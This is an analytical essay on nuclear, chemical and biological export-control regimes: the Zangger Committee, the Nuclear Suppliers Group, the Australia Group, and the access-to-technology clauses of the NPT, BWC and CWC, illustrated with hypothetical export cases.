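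The conference ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and ended without a consensus document. Its president, Đỗ Hùng Việt of Vietnam, had produced four drafts, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) reports that he withheld the last because delegates could not agree on how to address Iran's nuclear programme and the US-Israeli war on Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to a paragraph about Iran's non-compliance with the treaty. Russia, China and Iran also blocked the president's proposal for at least a procedural agreement on strengthening the review process.

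The conference therefore adopted no statement on export controls and did not endorse the committee. According to *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026), the outcome document would have reaffirmed the consensus decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. That would have given new support to the older passages on supplier arrangements. The parties' last agreed language on the subject dates from 2010.

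This failure is very weak evidence that the parties object to the committee or to its list of equipment such as pumps and centrifuges. Russia and China were among the sponsors of the committee's paper in March. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also each deadlocked over a single regional issue (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, identifies these issues as the Middle East and Ukraine, and adds that the clashes masked wide disappointment with weak drafts.

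### Acceptance or refusal

This history can be read as showing that the other parties have accepted the list. The IAEA has circulated it to all its member states since 1974, and committee members have explained it in papers for successive review conferences, so any party that disagreed has had half a century to object. The passages the members reproduce contain requests and complaints about access, but no claim that the list is a wrong reading of Article III.2. Members chose these passages, though the paper containing them is meant to cover every conference.

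Silence counts as agreement only when the circumstances call for a reaction, and the list's conditions fall mainly on countries outside the treaty. Peru loses nothing when an exporter demands safeguards on a reactor in Pakistan, so Peru's silence may show only that it doesn't mind. The commission also cautioned against presuming that a party agrees with a treaty-created expert body's reading because it says nothing about it. The Zangger Committee differs from such bodies because the NPT does not mention it and its members are governments, whose practice can count in ways that experts' opinions cannot. Still, it would be odd to infer consent more readily from silence about a group that the treaty did not create.

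The opposite reading, that the parties deliberately withheld endorsement, rests mostly on the 2000 conference. Delegates had a draft that named the committee and invited all states to adopt its understandings. The final document they agreed on recommended periodic review of the list but left out the name and the invitation. On its website, the Zangger Committee says they were left out because the passage became linked to issues unrelated to export controls, and the conference ended before delegates could settle those issues. That may well be true, but the committee is an interested party.

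It doesn't explain 2010, when delegates again agreed on a final document and again used a phrase that could cover any exporters' group. They also attributed to "numerous States" the argument that export controls make trade easier, and added "in the view of those States", which is how diplomats record a claim that some of them don't share. Committee members later sought an endorsement for 2026, which suggests they didn't think they already had one.

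The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have agreed that Article III.2 needs a list and that the list should keep up with technology. This agreement plausibly counts under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. But the parties have not agreed that the Zangger Committee's list is the correct one, so its individual entries remain supplementary evidence under Article 32 of the Convention, stronger for some goods than for others.

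In the Indonesian case, a pump built to circulate coolant through a reactor is "especially designed" for the use of nuclear material on any ordinary reading, so the pumps would put Indonesia in breach even if the committee had never met. A breach is harder to establish for heavy-water plant equipment, because such a plant handles no nuclear material. The list would be the main evidence against Indonesia, whose lawyers could cite the Belgian, Italian and Swiss objection of 1977. That would be a respectable defence, but Indonesia might never have to present it, since the NPT has no clause that sends disputes to a court.

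### What binds the members and their firms

Members might still have bound themselves through their letters to the IAEA. A state can take on a legal obligation by a public declaration, without a treaty, if it intends to be bound. In December 1974, three months after the IAEA published the first letters, the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself in this way by announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests.

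The committee's letters are public and formal, but the governments don't seem to have intended to bind themselves legally. Each wrote that it had decided to act in accordance with certain procedures, which is a statement of policy, and each kept its discretion over how to interpret them. In 1990 many members asked the IAEA to circulate, along with their letters, the history containing the phrase "no status in international law". A member that stopped applying an entry on the committee's list would annoy its partners, but it probably wouldn't break international law unless a particular sale violated Article III.2 itself.

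The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) says the members' declarations put the committee's decisions into "legal effect". This is true only through national law, since the list binds a firm once the firm's own government has written it into export legislation.

National laws also matter for the treaty's meaning, because the International Law Commission counts legislation and court decisions as practice. Each additional party that writes the committee's list into its law to carry out Article III.2 strengthens the case that the list is a correct interpretation of the treaty. But committee members also apply the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, and a law that only carries those out is no evidence of what the NPT requires.

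## The Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group compared

All 39 governments on the Zangger Committee also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose rules are broader and usually stricter. Exporters founded the NSG four years after the committee first met, because India's nuclear test had persuaded them that their conditions of sale were too weak. They also needed the cooperation of France, which had refused to join the NPT.

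### India's test and the London meetings

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water, according to the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026). Canada had agreed to supply the reactor in the 1950s, before the NPT existed, so the sale broke no treaty rule.

The conditions that the Zangger Committee published three months after India's 1974 nuclear test would have put the plutonium from a new Canadian reactor under safeguards. But they would have let India run other reactors without inspections, and they did not cover designs or know-how.

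In 1975 the governments of Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany met in London to discuss stricter terms. More exporters joined them between 1976 and 1978. The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of these meetings, which, according to the group, brought together members of the Zangger Committee and states outside the NPT.

Of the seven founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, only France had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the others needed it to take part. In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, though both deals later collapsed. If the other six had tightened their export terms alone, customers could have gone to French firms. But France was unlikely to join the Zangger Committee, because the committee's stated task was to carry out the treaty France rejected.

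The NSG was probably kept separate from the NPT mainly because of France, which did not join the treaty until 1992. The NSG's own history does not give this reason. The best evidence for it is in Stewart's history, based on British archives, which reports the US official Charles Van Doren's later view that the Zangger Committee's link to the treaty had put off exporters such as France. The exporters also wanted to control technology and to discourage some sales altogether, and Article III.2 of the NPT gave them no basis for either.

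### What the 1978 guidelines added

The IAEA published the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines in 1978 as information circular INFCIRC/254. Participants started from the Zangger Committee's work on a trigger list and added more conditions, requiring buyers to protect the goods against theft and to get the supplier's consent before reselling the most sensitive ones.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines also covered the technology for plants that enrich uranium, reprocess used fuel or make heavy water. A buyer can copy the design of an imported plant, and safeguards on the original may not cover the copy. Under the 1978 text, a country that bought such a plant or its technology had to accept IAEA safeguards on any plant of the same type that it built within an agreed period.

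The NSG differed most from the Zangger Committee in calling for restraint. Article III.2 sets a condition for sales and does not restrict any sale that meets it. The NSG's guidelines called on suppliers to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants even to buyers who would accept every safeguard, because such plants can make bomb material directly.

Like the committee, the NSG settled in its 1978 guidelines for safeguards on the exported goods and the material connected with them, rather than requiring full-scope safeguards. The group was then inactive until 1991.

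### The reforms of 1992

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted full-scope safeguards, yet inspectors who entered the country after the 1991 Gulf War found an advanced secret weapons programme. In *Arms Control, Disarmament and Security in the Post-Cold War World*, Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans (1992), conceded that the NPT and the IAEA did not cover hidden work of this kind. The NSG's history does not name Iraq, but it describes the gap in export controls that let an NPT party buy dual-use goods the guidelines did not cover and use them to build its own trigger-list items.

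At a plenary in Warsaw in 1992, participants in the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted separate guidelines for dual-use goods, covering 65 items by Evans's count. They also set up a system for governments to tell each other when they refuse an export.

The same plenary made full-scope safeguards a condition for significant new exports of trigger-list goods to any non-nuclear-weapon state. The rule mattered for countries such as India, Israel and Pakistan, but it would not have stopped Iraq, which already had full-scope safeguards. A committee of the 1990 NPT review conference had recommended the rule before the discoveries in Iraq, along with coordinated controls on goods outside Article III.2, such as tritium, a form of hydrogen that can boost a nuclear explosion. The NSG acted on both recommendations.

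Evans said all major suppliers except China would now insist on full-scope safeguards. China joined the NSG in 2004. A year later, participants added a procedure for suspending nuclear transfers to countries that break their safeguards agreements. They also agreed that suppliers and buyers should arrange fallback safeguards in case the IAEA could no longer apply its own in a country.

### The rules side by side

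| | Zangger Committee | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Article III.2 of the NPT | Participants' own policy |
| Who may join | NPT parties that supply listed goods or could do so | Suppliers in the NPT, a regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty or an equivalent agreement |
| Items covered | Nuclear material; equipment and material "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use | Largely the same goods, plus dual-use goods |
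| Condition of supply to non-nuclear-weapon states | Safeguards on the exported goods and the nuclear material connected with them | Full-scope safeguards for trigger-list goods |
| Technology | None | Designs, know-how and software for listed goods |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Same conditions as for other listed goods | Restraint, with detailed conditions since 2011 |

All 48 NSG participants are now NPT parties, so the difference in who may join has little effect today. It did matter for Brazil, which took part from 1996, two years before it joined the NPT, and qualified through the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. The NSG also treats its entry criteria as factors to consider, which leaves room for an exception. In 2022 its chair reported that participants were still discussing whether states outside the NPT could take part, according to a statement in the *NPT Briefing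 Book 2026*.

Article III.2 leaves out technology because safeguards work by tracking nuclear material. An inspector can count fuel rods and measure plutonium, but a centrifuge drawing contains no nuclear material, and its owner can email it abroad. The NSG can decide to control such drawings, but the Zangger Committee can't extend Article III.2 to them by reinterpreting "equipment", because the article covers goods that handle nuclear material.

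The NSG calls its trigger list illustrative, meaning that the entries are examples of especially designed equipment, while its dual-use list is definitive and covers only the goods it describes.

### Three test sales

South Korea, which belongs to both clubs, has an order from Pakistan, a state outside the NPT, for a power reactor. Pakistan will accept safeguards on that reactor and its fuel, but not on its other nuclear plants.

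The Zangger Committee's rules allow the sale if Pakistan also promises not to use the reactor's material in explosives and accepts the restriction on re-exports. The committee's conditions follow the wording of Article III.2, which concerns the material involved in the sale.

Under the Zangger Committee's terms, South Korea could sell Pakistan a reactor if that reactor were under safeguards. The NSG's 1992 rule requires safeguards on all of the buyer's nuclear material, so South Korea would have to refuse unless the contract predated the rule. One argument for the stricter condition is that a safeguarded reactor can still help a weapons programme indirectly. If Pakistan imports fuel for its power stations, it can save its own uranium for bombs. The other argument is fairness to NPT members, who must open all their nuclear material to inspection. If Pakistan could buy the same reactor while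 opening only one site, staying outside the treaty would look like the better deal. India can buy on terms much like the committee's, under an exception the NSG made in 2008.

A Swiss firm wants to sell a computer-controlled milling machine to a Malaysian company that makes turbine blades. The machine is dual-use because it is also precise enough to shape centrifuge parts.

The Zangger Committee has no rule for the sale of a machine designed for general industry, because such a machine is not "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, whatever its buyer does with it.

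Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, the firm needs a licence if the machine is precise enough to fall within the entry on machine tools. The group says these controls are for goods that could make a "major contribution" to a nuclear explosive, nuclear terrorism or nuclear work outside safeguards. Swiss officials would look at the factory, the order and the risk of diversion. They would not have to require full-scope safeguards, because that rule covers only the trigger list, and an inspector would have little to measure on a milling machine that never touches uranium. They could therefore license the same machine for a turbine factory in Pakistan if they were satisfied about its use, although they would have more reason to worry.

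The buyer of an enrichment plant may be an NPT member that has all its nuclear material under safeguards and has never broken its agreement with the IAEA.

The Zangger Committee's rules allow the supplier to sell the plant. It is on the trigger list, but the buyer's existing safeguards meet the treaty's condition. The buyer need only use the trigger list when it decides on re-exports.

The NSG's rules make this the hardest of the three sales to an NPT member. Under the guidelines that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2011) adopted after years of negotiation, the buyer must follow the guidelines too and have reported to the Security Council that it has effective export controls. It must accept IAEA safety standards and agreed protection against theft. It must also sign an agreement with the supplier's government that commits it to peaceful use, limits on retransfer and safeguards "in perpetuity",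 which would continue even if the buyer left the NPT.

The 2011 revision also required buyers to accept more intrusive inspections, normally under an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more power to look for undeclared nuclear work. A buyer that meets every condition can still be refused, because the supplier must also be satisfied that the plant won't contribute to proliferation. These extra demands exist because an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make weapons material, and inspectors can report a diversion but can't physically prevent it. In 2024 participants finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practice, and according to Tropepi, who spoke for the chair in 2026, they left the special arrangements they had reviewed unchanged.

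The United States campaigned for the strictest rule and is now testing it. In July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia, an NPT member. The Arms Control Association reports that the agreement could let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium up to 20 percent, a level from which it could quickly reach weapons grade. Saudi Arabia would not have to adopt an Additional Protocol. Instead, a bilateral agreement would add safeguards only at declared sites where the two countries cooperate. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has threatened to acquire nuclear weapons if Iran does.

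The association argues that Washington is undermining its own guidelines. That seems right about the policy, but the agreement isn't yet a sale of a plant. An American official could still refuse a licence until Saudi Arabia accepted the protocol. If the United States sold a plant without the protocol in place, the sale would depart from the NSG's guidelines but not necessarily break the NPT, and the other 47 participants could do little but protest.

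### How NPT parties took up the full-scope condition

In 1995 the parties to the NPT, which had an initial term of 25 years, extended it indefinitely and adopted a set of principles and objectives as Decision 2. Under paragraph 12, which the Zangger Committee reprints in its 2026 paper, new arrangements for supplying nuclear material and especially designed goods to non-nuclear-weapon states "should require, as a necessary precondition, acceptance of the Agency's ...". Buyers should also make legally binding commitments not to acquire nuclear weapons.

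A committee of the 1990 conference recommended the full-scope requirement, though there was no final document to back it. The NSG adopted the requirement in 1992, and the parties endorsed it in 1995. The NSG calls this evidence of the "conviction of the international community". It is certainly better evidence than the Zangger Committee has for its own conditions, because the parties approved the full-scope requirement itself. The NSG's rule therefore has clearer political support than the Zangger Committee's, even though the NSG is independent of the treaty and the Committee is supposed to carry it out.

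Most parties had good reason to agree to the condition. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT had already promised full-scope safeguards, so it added no obligation for them and removed an advantage for countries outside the treaty. Decision 2 did not endorse restraint on enrichment or controls on dual-use goods, which, by contrast, can affect purchases by NPT members.

Paragraph 12 is better understood as an agreed policy for future trade than as an interpretation of Article III.2. The parties wrote "should", and they limited the condition to new supply arrangements. If they had thought the treaty already required full-scope safeguards for every sale, they would have had no reason to exempt older contracts. Ignoring the policy would be politically awkward for a party, but the policy does not change the legal minimum in Article III.2.

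The Zangger Committee has kept its conditions at that minimum. Its 2026 paper reprints paragraph 12 in an annex, but the body still sets out safeguards item by item.

### Is the older committee redundant?

The case for closing the Zangger Committee is that it largely duplicates the NSG. All its members also apply the NSG's guidelines, which cover nearly everything on the committee's list and set stricter terms. The NSG decides what belongs on its own trigger list by asking whether an item is "especially designed or prepared", the same question the committee exists to answer. The committee's rules would not stop anything that the NSG's rules allowed in any of the three test sales.

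The Zangger Committee now aligns much of its technical work with that of the younger NSG. In 2007 its members agreed on procedures to make it easier to harmonise their trigger list with the NSG's. The clarification on heavy water, for example, appeared in the NSG's list first. With harmonised lists, companies and customs officers don't have to compare two descriptions of the same item, but the purpose of the second list becomes less clear.

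The NSG also has the broader agenda. The *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), from South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, covers the group's thirty-fourth plenary, held in Cape Town from 21 to 25 July 2025, the group's fiftieth anniversary year. Participants reaffirmed their commitment to the guidelines and welcomed the growing number of states that follow them. By the Nuclear Suppliers Group's account, they also finished revising their advice on transfers of know-how and met African governments that use the guidelines or are considering them. The chair of the Zangger Committee is a permanent observer at these plenaries. According to slides by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the IAEA published the list changes from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 plenaries together in April 2026. All of these developments are minor compared with the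 reforms of 1992 and 2011.

The best argument for keeping the committee is legal. A government that controls centrifuges only because of the NSG is following a policy, so its controls are not evidence of what the NPT requires. If the committee closed, Article III.2 would still bind its members, but they would lose their main shared record of what the article means.

The Zangger Committee's limited membership is useful for the same reason. Both clubs work by consensus, so if the NSG admitted a state outside the NPT, that state could veto changes to the NSG's trigger list. In the Zangger Committee, only treaty parties could have a veto. The committee also restricts its outreach programme to NPT parties and describes it as technical, not political, so it can plausibly discuss an exporter's treaty obligations without asking the exporter to accept the NSG's wider policies.

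The critics are right about licensing, since the committee's members would probably refuse the same sales if it disappeared. But it costs little to run, with the British mission in Vienna serving as its secretariat, and it keeps the NPT's legal requirements separate from supplier policy, while the NSG's guidelines mix the two. If Pakistan wants a reactor without any safeguards, a supplier can refuse on the grounds that the NPT forbids the sale. If Pakistan offers safeguards on that reactor alone, the supplier has to base its refusal on the NSG's policy and the political support that policy won in 1995.

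## What the treaties promise about access to technology

Pakistan never joined the NPT, so a supplier that refuses to sell it a reactor breaks no promise in that treaty. Members are in a stronger position because each of the three treaties has an access clause. Each clause contains several duties, some much stricter than others, though diplomats often cite the clauses as if they made a single promise.

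### The clauses side by side

| Duty | NPT | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid hampering development | Article III.3, for safeguards only | Article X.2, for the whole convention | Article XI.1, for the whole convention |
| Facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" | Article IV.2 | Article X.1 | Article XI.2(b) |
| Help develop peaceful uses, if "in a position to do so" | Article IV.2 | Article X.1 | Not in Article XI |
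| Keep no incompatible restrictions on trade | None | None | Article XI.2(c) |
| Review national trade rules | None | None | Article XI.2(e) |
| Main qualifier | "in conformity with" Articles I and II | "in accordance with the provisions of the Convention" | "Subject to the provisions of this Convention" |

The duty to facilitate exchange is almost identical in all three treaties. Members "undertake to facilitate, and have the right to participate in, the fullest possible exchange" of goods and information for peaceful purposes. A buyer can take "fullest possible" to mean that a government must allow every sale it can. An exporter can answer that sales that would help a weapons programme are not possible, and the treaties don't specify who decides between these readings.

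Under the first paragraph of Article IV of the NPT, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. This protects a right that states already have, but it doesn't oblige anyone to sell them a reactor. States must also exercise the right "in conformity with" Articles I and II, which ban spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons, so a state that is building a bomb can't rely on it.

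Article III.3 of the NPT applies only to safeguards, which it requires parties to carry out in a way designed to avoid hampering economic or technological development. If Swiss officials refused to license the export of a milling machine to a Malaysian factory, their refusal would not be a safeguard, so Malaysia would have to base its complaint on Article IV.

The BWC's duty not to hamper development applies to the whole convention, including Article III, which forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons. In 1991 the parties agreed by consensus on how this duty and Article III fit together. According to the BWC Third Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992), Article III "should not be used to impose restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers for peaceful purposes. The same declaration says that governments should authorise relevant transfers only when the intended use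 is a permitted one. A government can hardly establish the intended use without some kind of check, so the two statements are consistent only if checking a transfer does not count as restricting it.

### What Article XI of the CWC demands

The CWC's clause, given in full in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XI*, is the most demanding of the three. The two older treaties require members to act in a manner "designed" to avoid hampering development, so an honest attempt is probably enough. The CWC requires them to act in a manner "which avoids hampering" it, so the result matters too.

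Paragraph 2 opens with "Subject to the provisions of this Convention", so the rest of it is subordinate to Article I, which forbids members to help anyone make chemical weapons. Subparagraph (a) recognises a right to produce, transfer and use chemicals, and (b) contains the duty to facilitate exchange. The disputes about export controls mostly concern (c), (d) and (e).

Suppose a mining company in Kenya, a CWC member, orders sodium cyanide from a German manufacturer to extract gold. Sodium cyanide is on the Australia Group's list but not in the CWC's schedules, so the German firm needs an export licence that the CWC doesn't require.

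Subparagraph (c) forbids members to maintain restrictions "among themselves" that impede peaceful trade and are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". Germany's licence requirement applies to trade with another member and probably impedes it a little, since even an approved order takes longer. Compliance therefore depends on whether the requirement is compatible with Germany's obligations under the Convention.

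Germany would break (c) if it refused the licence to protect a rival mine from competition, because nothing in the convention calls for such a refusal. It would comply if it refused because officials found that the Kenyan mine didn't exist, since Article I gives it a reason to keep the cyanide from unknown buyers. The licence requirement is harder to judge, because honest buyers must meet it too. Germany can argue that it can't obey Article I without checking buyers. Kenya can reply that the convention also obliges Germany to facilitate exchange, so a check that burdens trade more than necessary is incompatible with that obligation.

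Germany could not avoid the prohibition in (c) by arguing that it had agreed the control with other exporters, because (c) expressly includes restrictions "in any international agreements".

Subparagraph (d) bars members from using the convention as grounds for measures that it neither provides for nor permits, and from using another international agreement to pursue an objective inconsistent with the convention. Germany would comply with the first prohibition if it could show that the convention permits its licence requirement, or if it based the requirement on its own security policy without citing the convention. A treaty-anchored club therefore has to show that the treaty permits its controls, while a free-standing club can avoid that test by making no claim about the treaty. The free-standing club would still have to satisfy (c), which applies whatever reason a government gives.

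The second part of (d) would apply to an agreement whose real purpose was, for example, to keep poorer members from building a chemical industry. An agreement to keep precursors away from weapons makers has the same objective as the convention, even if it also slows legitimate trade.

**Subparagraph (e)** requires members to review their existing rules on the chemical trade "in order to render them consistent with the object and purpose of this Convention". Germany, for example, would have to examine its rules and change any that were inconsistent, but if it concluded in good faith that there were none, it wouldn't have to change anything. A government that never reviewed its rules would be in breach, but other members might find this hard to prove, because (e) sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to report the outcome. The standard is vague, since the convention's main purpose is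 to eliminate chemical weapons but its preamble also expresses a desire to promote free trade in chemicals.

### How negotiators arrived at the text

Article XI of the CWC took its final form in the summer of 1992. The Conference on Disarmament (1992), the Geneva forum that negotiated the convention, reported that twelve developing countries, including China, Egypt, India, Iran and Pakistan, submitted a paper on the article in June. Abdelhamid Semichi, an Algerian ambassador, then led the talks on the article. Prakash Shah of India and Stephen Ledogar of the United States were the main advocates.

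Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany, who chaired the negotiations on the convention, presented the result as part of a wider balance in which members would open their chemical plants to inspection and review restrictions on the chemical trade, aiming to remove them for members in full compliance. His description goes further than subparagraph (e), which requires members to make their rules consistent with the convention but does not mention removing restrictions. It is much closer to a separate pledge that the Australia Group had made that August.

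Several governments put on record that the article was too weak:

- Pakistan complained that it did not address the demand to dismantle "discriminatory" export controls such as the Australia Group's once the convention was in force.
- China objected that the draft did not expressly provide for removing discriminatory restrictions on trade between members.
- Egypt thought that the words "avoid hampering" still left members to absorb damage to their development.
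- Iran contrasted the clear duties on verification with Article XI, under which members would have to rely on the good faith of countries with advanced chemical industries. It did say that late discussions had led to a common understanding on the article.

These complaints are useful, though not conclusive, evidence of what the text means. If the negotiators had understood Article XI to abolish the Australia Group's controls, Pakistan would have had no reason to complain that it didn't. But a delegation can ask for clearer wording while believing that the existing wording already supports its view. The United Kingdom also denied that such national statements had any authority for interpreting the treaty. Eleven other delegations shared its position, including Argentina, Brazil, Nigeria, Peru and Venezuela, so the dispute wasn't only between rich exporters and poor buyers. The United States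 said that the text "clearly speaks for itself".

### Why a disarmament treaty promises trade

A treaty against chemical weapons offers little protection to a country that is unlikely to face a chemical attack, but members must still file declarations, admit inspectors and contribute to the OPCW's budget. Zanders and French (1999) argue in *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that for many developing countries in this position, access to chemicals and technology may be the only reason to join.

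A country with an armed and hostile neighbour worries less about what it would gain from the treaty than about whether its rival would gain more, for instance by keeping a secret stockpile after everyone else had disarmed. Cheaper chemicals can't make up for that risk, so Zanders and French consider Article XI irrelevant to such a country's decision whether to join.

The article's membership figures date from May 1998, a year after the CWC entered into force. By then 166 states had signed the convention, though 59 had not yet ratified it, and 26 had not signed. Ten of the 26 were small island states. (The article puts the number of others at 17, but its lists contain 16.) Eleven of the 16 were in two regions. Egypt, Eritrea, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Somalia, Sudan and Syria belonged to what the article treats as the Middle Eastern security region, and Angola, Botswana and Mozambique to the southern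 African one.

Fear of an armed rival best explains the decisions of the Arab states closest to the conflict with Israel. Egypt and several others refused to give up the option of chemical weapons while Israel stayed outside the NPT. Israel signed the CWC in 1993 but then announced it would not ratify it. Trade mattered more to states further from the conflict. Most Gulf monarchies joined the CWC despite calls from the Arab League to stay out. They relied on outside powers for their defence, and Article XI offered some protection for their oil-based economies. Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia traded in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals and stood to lose from the convention's restrictions on trade with non-members.

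The clearest support for the argument comes from the states between the two regions. They faced no serious chemical threat, yet all but São Tomé and Príncipe had signed the convention. Several Central African governments stressed Article XI when they explained why they had signed. Cameroon and Kenya, which linked the convention closely to their economic development, had already ratified it.

But a promise of access is worth little to a country with almost no chemical industry. Zanders and French suggest that in Angola and Mozambique, the cost of carrying out the convention could easily have cancelled out any gain from Article XI. São Tomé and Príncipe faced no threat and had no industry to develop, so the convention would have brought it only costs.

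Trade also does little to explain why some rival states joined. India and Pakistan jointly renounced chemical weapons in August 1992, five months before the CWC opened for signature, and both later ratified it. Argentina, Brazil and Chile had made a similar declaration in 1991. Zanders and French think these mutual pledges made joining safer, because each government knew its neighbour had accepted the same limit. Article XI was then an additional benefit.

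Later events mostly fit this account. The authors expected the three southern African countries to join before long. Botswana and Mozambique had joined by 2000, but Angola did not join until 2015. Of the eleven holdouts in the two regions, only Egypt is still outside the convention. Iraq joined after the American-led invasion of 2003 overthrew its government, and Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, so access to chemicals is unlikely to have persuaded either country.

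Article XI's own contribution to the remaining growth is harder to estimate. Rogelio Pfirter, then head of the OPCW, said the benefits of cooperation had helped bring about "unprecedented growth in membership". But in his foreword to *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, edited by Thakur and Haru (2006), he counted protection against chemical attack and help with legislation among those benefits. The convention's ban on selling certain chemicals to non-members also pushed states to join, and would have done so without any promise of access.

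### Three readings of an access clause

A government has reason to read the access clauses broadly if it joined for trade, and narrowly if it joined mainly for security. Governments' positions fall into roughly three readings, though they have not usually described their positions this way.

On the reading that members have **a right to be supplied**, Germany would have to make sure that the Kenyan mine could get its cyanide, if necessary by finding another seller. None of the governments that objected in 1992 went quite this far. Zanders and French come closest when they describe Article XI as dealing with members' right "to have access to" certain chemicals and technologies, but access could also mean freedom to buy from a willing seller. The BWC's parties moved in this direction in 1991, when they urged developed countries to adopt "positive measures" to promote the transfer of biotechnology.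 The treaties give that appeal limited support, because the duty in the NPT and the BWC to help develop peaceful uses doesn't entitle a particular buyer to a particular item.

Under a right not to be obstructed, the German government need not find a seller for an honest Kenyan buyer, but it must not block a German firm that is willing to sell. Pakistan and China wanted the Chemical Weapons Convention to say this clearly. African governments took a similar view in the years before the convention entered into force, expressing strong reservations about keeping the Australia Group. According to Zanders and French, developing countries argued that the convention already controlled the most dangerous chemicals, so members needed no additional controls against each other.

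The treaties can be read as imposing a duty of good-faith effort. On this reading, Germany may require a licence and may refuse it, but it must consider the application honestly and drop controls that it no longer needs. France took roughly this position in 1992, supported by 17 other delegations, including Germany, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. It said that countries that accepted inspections and kept their obligations "should expect to benefit" from a relaxation of other members' controls. This wording stops short of giving them a right to that relaxation, and France did not say how soon it should come. The OPCW leaves similar room for judgement when it calls upholding the ban while promoting peaceful trade "a very delicate balancing-act".

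A duty to make a good-faith effort fits the NPT and the BWC best, because their main verb is "facilitate" and neither treaty expressly prohibits trade restrictions. That reading doesn't fully explain the CWC. If members only had to try, Article XI(2)(c) would add almost nothing to the duties in (b) and (e). Subparagraph (c) is worded as a prohibition, so the CWC probably gives members a right not to be obstructed, limited by whatever Article I requires of the exporter.

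A Kenyan complaint about cyanide would therefore have a firmer basis than a Malaysian complaint about a milling machine for nuclear work, even if German and Swiss officials had handled the two applications the same way. But if the German manufacturer preferred to sell its cyanide to someone else, Kenya would have no good claim against Germany under Article XI.

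## Why the Australia Group continued after the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Australia Group is older than the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), and many people expected the treaty to replace it. In August 1992 its members told the treaty's negotiators that they would review their chemical controls, with the aim of lifting them for countries that complied with the treaty. The controls remain, and the group's lists are now longer. Because Germany applies these lists, for example, a Kenyan gold mine has to wait for a German licence to buy sodium cyanide.

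### Fifteen exporters in Brussels

Iran complained to the UN in November 1983 that Iraq was attacking its troops with chemical weapons. UN specialists investigated in 1984 and confirmed the use of mustard gas. The Australian lawyer McCormack writes in *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* that press reports soon suggested Iraq was also making a nerve agent, or was about to. The chemicals had reportedly come from Western countries, and private West German firms had built the plant.

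Several exporting governments responded by requiring licences, each with its own list of chemicals. Australia's list of August 1984 had eight. The Australia Group's *Background Paper* says that these controls differed in scope and application and that buyers were trying to get round them. A chemical might need a licence in one country but not in another. In April 1985 Australia proposed a meeting of the governments that had introduced licensing, and 15 of them met at its embassy in Brussels that June.

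Nuclear exporters had first met in Vienna for a similar reason, but they had a treaty article to interpret. The chemical exporters had only the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war but not their production or stockpiling.

Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist, drew up the group's first list, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*. It covered precursors, which are chemicals that can be made into chemical weapons. By the early 1990s the list had grown to 54 chemicals. Brockmann (2025) recounts in *The Australia Group at 40* that members tightened their controls considerably after the Rabta affair of the late 1980s, in which a network of Western suppliers helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant. They added a list of manufacturing equipment in December 1991 and began to cover biological items at about the same time.

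The Australia Group says that a government refuses a licence only when it has a particular concern that someone will divert the goods to weapons.

Most people who wrote about the group in those years treated it as temporary. McCormack, writing just after the CWC opened for signature, described it as a measure to slow proliferation until the convention entered into force. *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an editorial in the September 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin, called it "only a stop-gap". But the group had no founding treaty and therefore no expiry date. Its members had never agreed to close it, and in public they had agreed only to a single statement.

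### The statement of 6 August 1992

Paul O'Sullivan, the Australian ambassador, was president of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in the last days of the CWC talks. At the end of his final session in the chair, he raised the argument over Article XI, the treaty's access clause. He said the Australia Group had begun its consultations when there was no global agreement on export controls. Its members had authorised him to make a statement on behalf of 22 governments to help dispel some of the concerns delegates had expressed.

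The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport de la Conférence du désarmement* (1992), the French record of the session, contains the full text of the members' statement. The members welcomed the convention as a unique chance to eliminate an entire category of weapons. They said that greater security should bring more cooperation between states, and they undertook to respect Article XI in full. They also warned that parties had to be extremely vigilant because some chemicals and equipment could serve banned purposes. Otherwise, the wish to offer everyone the widest opportunities for development could lead to proliferation.

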